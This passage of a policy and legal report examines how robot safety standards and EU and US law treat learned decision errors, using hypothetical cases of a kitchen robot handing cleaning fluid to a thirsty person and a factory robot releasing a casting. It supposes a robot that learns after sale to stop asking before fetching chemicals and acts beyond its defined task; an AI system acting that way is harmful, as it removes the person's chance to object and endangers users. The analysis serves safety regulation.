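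The level 3 question comes too late to help a person who has already drunk the cleaning fluid. The level 4 question could reveal the problem beforehand, if somebody asked the robot what it would do when a person reached for that shelf after dinner. Few users would think to ask that, but an assessor could put hundreds of such questions to a robot in an afternoon. The answers would be useful only if they matched what the robot does, and a language model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with its behaviour.

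Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that fetches drinks, reminds its user to take medicine and calls for help after a fall. The user collapses, and the robot doesn't raise the alarm. When they wrote, the family would have had to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why. The paper proposes investigating such accidents as rigorously as air accidents, to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat.

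An investigator of the kitchen accident would need a record of the goals the robot considered and their scores, because the handover would look perfect in the usual data on position, speed and force. The scores would show that the robot acted on the goal of a drink despite giving it a 26% chance.

Reports of harmless mistakes may be even more valuable. Winfield and colleagues write that the health service in England receives over 2 million reports of safety incidents a year, of which about 50,000, or one in 40, involve moderate or severe harm or death. On the earlier invented figure of one poisoning per 500 wrong handovers, each poisoning would come with 499 harmless mistakes to learn from. There are no comparable records for robots. A search of the US workplace safety regulator's records since 1984 found only 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal, which suggests that the records miss most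 minor accidents. Winfield and colleagues found even less data on robots outside factories.

Counting harmless mistakes reduces privacy, though. The robot might have to watch whether the person puts the bottle back, and many people won't want a permanent record of what they do in their kitchen. A maker could store only the seconds of video around each handover and delete them once the robot has recorded the outcome.

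### Five kinds of remedy

| Remedy | Where it appears | Effect on the kitchen robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wider hazard list | ISO 13482 already lists wrong decisions; the published scopes of ISO's new drafts don't | The maker has to think about wrong handovers | It doesn't settle how safe is safe enough |
| A process duty | BS 8611, China's planned rules on training, and the IEEE group's call for analysis of functional insufficiencies | The maker looks for ambiguous reaches before selling the robot | The result depends on who does the work |
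| A test method | NIST's proposal and the IEEE group's suggested tests | A new test could count how often the robot offers the wrong bottle | The proposed tests measure physical performance, and no test of practical length can show that an error is very rare |
| A limit on what the robot may decide alone | None of the new proposals, judging by what is public | The robot asks before it fetches a chemical, or leaves chemicals alone | The robot is less useful, and the limit can miss a mislabelled bottle |
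| A duty to log and report | IEEE 7001 supports it, and Winfield and colleagues argue for investigation | The maker can learn from one accident and prevent the next | It doesn't protect the first victim |

A limit on decisions would do the most to prevent the poisoning, because it works even when the robot's inference is wrong. It would also be fairly easy to test without measuring how well the robot understands people. If a committee adopted the rule from the STPA example, an assessor could put twenty labelled bottles on a shelf, reach towards them in various ways, and fail any robot that released one before the assessor had named it.

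Deciding which choices to restrict is difficult, as is setting a monitor's limits. A process duty helps because it requires the maker to work out which mistakes could seriously injure the intended users, and logs from real homes can show mistakes the maker overlooked. The two ISO drafts could include any of these remedies without a change of scope, and both are at an early enough stage that there is still time to propose one.

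### Should learned behaviour have its own standard?

The main argument for a separate standard is that a robot can make the same mistake in a kitchen, a factory or a café. Each committee has to notice the problem and solve it for its own robots, and may not get another chance to revise its standard for years. A separate standard could be updated more quickly as models change. It could also draw on different expertise, because an expert in grippers may know little about whether a model's confidence is reliable.

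One argument against a general standard is that the danger depends on the object and the person, so such a standard couldn't give much guidance on cleaning fluid or castings. Another is that it could overlap with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will deal with AI in and around safety functions. Robot standards already confuse people, according to BSI's proposal for ISO 25874. There is also little agreement on how to measure wrong inferences about people.

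Whether a behaviour was learned may also be the wrong test for deciding what a standard covers. An engineer could write a rule by hand that makes the robot fetch cleaning fluid whenever someone reaches for the shelf after a meal. The person would be poisoned just as badly as if the robot had learned the rule, but a standard for learned behaviour wouldn't apply. The same standard would burden the maker of a learning robot that only handles towels.

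A better option would be a short type-B standard on wrong decisions, however the robot makes them. It could give makers a method, such as the decision table in the SACE guidance, for finding the dangerous ones. ISO 13482 and ISO 10218 could then refer to it and list the decisions that the robots they cover must not make alone. ISO 25874 could contain such a method if its committee stopped excluding the robots that most need it.

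## What does the law require of robots that learn or decide for themselves?

EU law covers learned decision errors because it requires a robot's maker to prevent dangerous situations, including those that arise without a fault. But if a learned model only chooses what the robot does and has no protective role, the maker usually assesses its own compliance, and no independent body has to examine the model. US law has no general requirement for a compliance assessment before sale and applies mostly after someone has been hurt.

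The claims about EU machinery law and the 2026 changes to the AI Act come from the adopted texts, which are free to read. The outlines of product liability and US law are based on lawyers' usual descriptions, so makers should check the details against the law of the relevant country or state.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

EU product laws set broad goals, called essential requirements, and leave most of the technical detail to standards. A manufacturer must meet these requirements but can choose how. The easiest way is usually to follow a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write or adopt at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

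ISO published the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 in February of that year, but the European Commission didn't cite the European version until 7 September 2026, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that a copyright dispute had put the citation in doubt. The dispute followed the Malamud ruling, in which the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in free access to certain harmonised standards. Free access could reduce the sales income that standards bodies partly rely on.

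The new edition is cited under the old Machinery Directive, which ends on 20 January 2027. The same decision repeals the whole list of cited standards from that day, so the new edition gives a presumption of conformity under the old law for about four and a half months. It needs a new citation to give that presumption under the new law. The European Commission (2026) told its machinery expert group in April that it was checking existing standards for gaps before citing them again.

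The September decision doesn't add or replace EN ISO 13482, the European version of the care-robot standard. Certifiers generally treat the 2014 edition as having been cited under the old directive since 2014, and makers can check its entry in the European Commission's *Summary of references of harmonised standards published in the Official Journal* (2024). The presumption of conformity from that citation also ends in January, and the Commission can't cite the second edition until the standards bodies publish it.

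### What the presumption leaves out

The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. The freely available parts of ISO 10218 contain no rule on wrong decisions, so the factory robot's integrator can't assume that following the standard is enough to let the robot decide for itself when to let go. The integrator could argue that the risk assessment required by the standard covers every hazard, but an authority could accept the integrator's method and still reject the result, because a duty to look for hazards doesn't itself control them.

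Under the new machinery law, an authority that finds a machine presents a risk must make its maker correct, withdraw or recall it, even if the machine meets every essential requirement. If the kitchen robot caused a few poisonings, a certificate would do little to protect its maker from such an order.

Even without a citation under the new law, makers still have to assess risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that they use current technical standards to do this and, to avoid liability, also consider the state of science and technology. For a care robot, that could include research on robots that ask when they are unsure, even though ISO 13482 has no test for this behavior.

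### The Machinery Regulation and the two accidents

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its essential requirements cover the dropped casting almost explicitly. No "piece held by the machinery" may fall or be ejected, and the rule makes no exception for a gripper that opened on command. It would be hard for the integrator to argue that the robot did its job by releasing the casting, and that the casting didn't "fall", when the worker hadn't yet taken the weight.

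It is less clear whether the law covers the cleaning fluid. One requirement addresses the risk of swallowing hazardous substances, but it covers only those that the machine produces, and the robot didn't produce the fluid. Another requires that products used while the machine is in use not endanger people. A broad reading could include the fluid, but the text then mentions filling and draining, which suggests that it means the machine's own fluids.

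The maker's clearest duty comes from the section on control systems, which requires these systems to "prevent hazardous situations from arising". Separate items cover hardware faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human mistakes. The general duty doesn't depend on any of these, so it applies even when the model works exactly as built.

The Regulation accepts that the state of the art may make some goals unattainable, in which case the maker must come as close as possible. The goal here is to prevent the hazardous situation, and a barcode check or a question can do that even if, as a maker could rightly argue, no model can always know what someone wants.

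The Regulation might not apply to the kitchen robot at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them, and a home robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. But a robot that fetches things for people is less clearly a household appliance than a washing machine is. The European standards bodies adopted ISO 13482 to support machinery law, which suggests that they regard care robots as machinery. The rest of this section assumes that they are right.

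### Rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The Regulation adds several duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
- The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space".
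- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on their safety-related decisions, which the maker has to keep for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and tell operators what it is going to do and why.

For all machines, the Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine itself makes while learning.

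Suppose the kitchen robot keeps learning after sale and asks the user whenever its best guess has a probability below 90%. In the earlier example, it gave cleaning a probability of 74%, so it would ask. Over a few months, it learns that this family cleans after 90% of meals, compared with 70% in its training data. For the same reach, the scores are now 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for cleaning and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for drinking, which makes the probability of cleaning about 92%. The robot now hands over the fluid without asking.

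Nothing has gone wrong with the learning, and the maker could have foreseen the result with a simple calculation, so the risk assessment would have to cover it. The maker might also have to lock the rule for chemicals so that the robot keeps asking however confident it becomes, because letting it learn to stop asking could lead to a hazardous situation.

The rule about a defined task lets the maker decide how narrowly to define it. Handing over cleaning fluid breaks the rule if the instructions define the task as fetching food, drink and tableware, but not if they define it as "helping in the kitchen". A narrow definition makes compliance easier to test, but it also makes every mistake outside it a breach, so a maker has some reason to prefer a vague one.

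The duty to explain planned actions comes closest to covering goal inference. A robot that announced what it was fetching and why would give the person a chance to object. But this duty is in the section on ergonomics, which concerns operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. The Regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The thirsty person probably counts as operating the robot, but a guest who receives the wrong plate may not.

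### Does a frozen model "evolve"?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and many robots use models that stop learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company with a commercial interest in assessments, argues that whether the term covers a system depends on what the system can do, not only on when it learns. On that view, a model that stopped learning before sale could still count as self-evolving.

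The purpose of the rules supports this reading. One ground for adding a technology to the list that requires independent assessment is uncertainty in existing methods of risk assessment, and freezing a neural network doesn't make its mistakes much easier to predict. But the ordinary meaning of the words counts against this reading, because the risk-assessment rule refers to an "intended evolution" during the machine's life, and a frozen model doesn't evolve.

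The narrower reading seems more natural for that rule, which would otherwise have little to apply to. The official guide may settle the matter. The Commission released draft chapters in November 2026, but IBF Solutions warns that they may change before final publication.

A maker who replaces a frozen model with a new one changes the robot. The Regulation treats some later changes as a "substantial modification", which makes whoever carries them out responsible as a manufacturer. A change qualifies only if the original manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for certain further protection. A factory that installs its own release model, and then needs a load sensor wired into the safety controls, could meet that test. The maker's planned updates don't meet it, though the maker must keep later robots in the series compliant. A private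 user who modifies a robot for their own use does not become a manufacturer.

### Who has to check the model?

Most makers may assess their own machines. They carry out the risk assessment, write the technical documentation, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The Regulation has special rules for two lists of categories. For everything on the stricter list, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that an EU country has approved for the job, must examine the design, audit the maker's quality system or check each unit. For the other list, makers can still assess their own machines if they follow harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, covering all the relevant requirements.

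The stricter list includes learned systems only if they have self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Applied to possible parts of the two robots, the rules give these results:

| Part | Does it perform a safety function? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers which bottle the person wants | No, it chooses a helpful action | The maker |
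| Ordinary code that checks barcodes, built into the robot | Yes, but it doesn't learn | The maker |
| Learned model that blocks an unsafe release | Yes | A notified body, if the model counts as self-evolving |
| Conventional person detector, sold separately | Yes | The maker, if harmonised standards for it cover all relevant requirements and the maker follows them; otherwise a notified body |

A goal-inference module that isn't a safety component must meet the essential requirements but doesn't need independent assessment. If the robot also has a learned safety system, such as a release blocker, the notified body's compulsory examination covers only that system. The notified body could approve the blocker without examining the goal-inference module whose mistakes the blocker has to catch.

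This gives makers a reason not to add a learned safeguard, since adding one may mean paying for an outside assessment they could otherwise avoid. ISO and IEC's usage levels for AI have the same weakness because they also classify a model by its effect on safety functions. This approach can be defended on the grounds that notified bodies have limited time and should give priority to learned components that people rely on for protection. That is a reasonable argument for assessing a stop function, but a weaker one for exempting a model that can put poison in someone's hand.

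A maker who avoids the assessment must still document the risk. Authorities can ask for the technical documentation, including source code when they need it to check compliance. But they don't have to read it before the first sale, and a maker who overlooked the hazard won't have documented it.

Similarly, the recording duty applies to safety systems, so it doesn't clearly require a record of the goals that the kitchen robot considered. The recorded data are also kept only to show conformity when an authority asks.

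### How the AI Act now treats robots

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to apply its requirements for high-risk systems directly to AI in machinery from August 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the Act where most high-risk obligations don't apply directly. It also requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation itself starts to apply.

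The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Several of these would help with goal inference, especially those on training data and monitoring after sale. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article by the German occupational safety and standardisation body KAN, says the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

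The new rules will cover only AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. For a model inside a machine, this generally means that the model is a safety component and that the machine must undergo third-party assessment. The kitchen robot's goal model may not meet either condition.

Under the amended Act, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component. A maker would naturally describe goal inference as user assistance. But under the next paragraph, an AI system is a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. A goal model that crashed during a handover might endanger the user. A wrong guess about the user's goal certainly can, and it could meet this test if it counts as a malfunction.

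This raises the same problem as functional safety, since the model in the 74% example did what its maker built it to do. A court might well define malfunction more broadly than an engineer would and include handing poison to a thirsty person. It might also decide that the possible consequences of a real breakdown are enough, so that it need not classify the wrong guess at all. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give a general method and leave room for guidance on particular sectors, but they do not include a complete list of high-risk products.

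That argument may not be enough, because the machine must also require third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation's list of products that need this assessment includes learned systems that ensure safety functions, but the definition it uses doesn't cover every component whose malfunction is dangerous. A robot whose only learned part is a goal model would normally not be listed. The 2028 requirements would then not apply to the model unless the Commission or the legislature changed the list.

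A robot can also fall under the high-risk rules as an emotion recognition system, a category the AI Act lists separately. The Act's definition covers systems that infer people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Despite the word "intentions", a robot that uses gaze and movement to infer that someone is reaching for a bottle is probably outside the definition, because the Act's explanatory text gives examples such as happiness and anger, and excludes detecting gestures unless the system uses them to infer emotions. A care robot that reads a face to decide whether someone is distressed is much closer to the definition. The high-risk rules for emotion recognition systems apply from 2 December 2027.

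### When a learned choice injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, relevant safety requirements and the effect of any ability to keep learning. This legal test suits learned decision errors better than the engineering concept of failure. A court can ask whether people are entitled to expect that a care robot won't offer them cleaning fluid as a drink, without first deciding whether the model malfunctioned.

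Proving the defect could still be difficult. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs and test results. The court must presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker can contest these presumptions. A maker that never recorded the goal scores cannot disclose them, although a court may be unsympathetic if the robot kept no record of its choices.

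Where national law permits it, the maker could argue that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence would be hard to use for the kitchen accident, because engineers have warned about dangerous robot decisions since at least 2010. The maker also generally can't escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after sale if it came from an update, or from learning, within the maker's control. If the person ignored a clear label, a court may reduce the compensation.

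ISO's 2019 guide to ISO 13482 already assumes that the manufacturer is responsible for the robot's autonomous decisions. The Directive lets injured people enforce something close to that responsibility, and may also make the supplier of a defective model liable. It also covers damage to private property, so someone whose hearing aid a robot put in the dishwasher could claim. Distress counts only if it amounts to medically recognised harm, so a person whom a robot wrongly began to undress may not be covered.

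Compliance with ISO 13482 or ISO 10218 would help the maker in court but wouldn't decide the case. Under the Directive, a maker isn't liable for a defect that results from obeying a legal requirement, but these standards are voluntary. The presumption of conformity is also a rule of machinery law and doesn't mean that a product is free of defects. A judge could accept that the kitchen robot met every force limit in the standard and still find the handover defective. A maker who ignored the standard could win by showing that its own design was at least as safe.

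### The United States relies on employers, recalls and lawsuits

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace rules on matters such as machine guards, but it has no standard specific to robots. For other dangers, it can enforce employers' "general duty" to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury.

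OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a practical remedy existed. Voluntary standards such as the US version of ISO 10218 are useful evidence of both. A casting that falls on someone's foot is plainly a recognised hazard. Without a clause on wrong decisions in the standard, OSHA would find it harder to show that the industry recognises a misread posture as a cause of that hazard, though the remedy could be the same load sensor. The duty falls on the employer, who may know much less about the model than the company that trained it.

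The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory rules for consumer robots, but it must rely on a voluntary standard instead if that standard would reduce the risk enough and most makers are likely to follow it. UL 3300 could be that standard for some service robots. The kitchen robot does not need approval before it goes on sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it to the commission within 24 hours, and the commission can then seek a recall.

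Injured people can also sue under state law. In design defect cases, courts in many states consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The kitchen robot's victim could cite the barcode check, or a robot that names the product and waits for an answer, as alternatives. Following a voluntary standard usually helps the maker's defence but doesn't settle the case. An injured factory worker usually can't sue their employer, because workers' compensation replaces that claim, but can often sue the robot's maker or integrator.

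This system lets companies try new designs quickly, and the threat of a large verdict may make a careful company consider hazards that no standard mentions. It works poorly for a small company that could go bankrupt after one accident, and it depends on people recognising the robot's part in the harm. If someone falls ill after drinking from an unlabelled bottle, the family may blame whoever filled it and not think to report the robot that handed it over.
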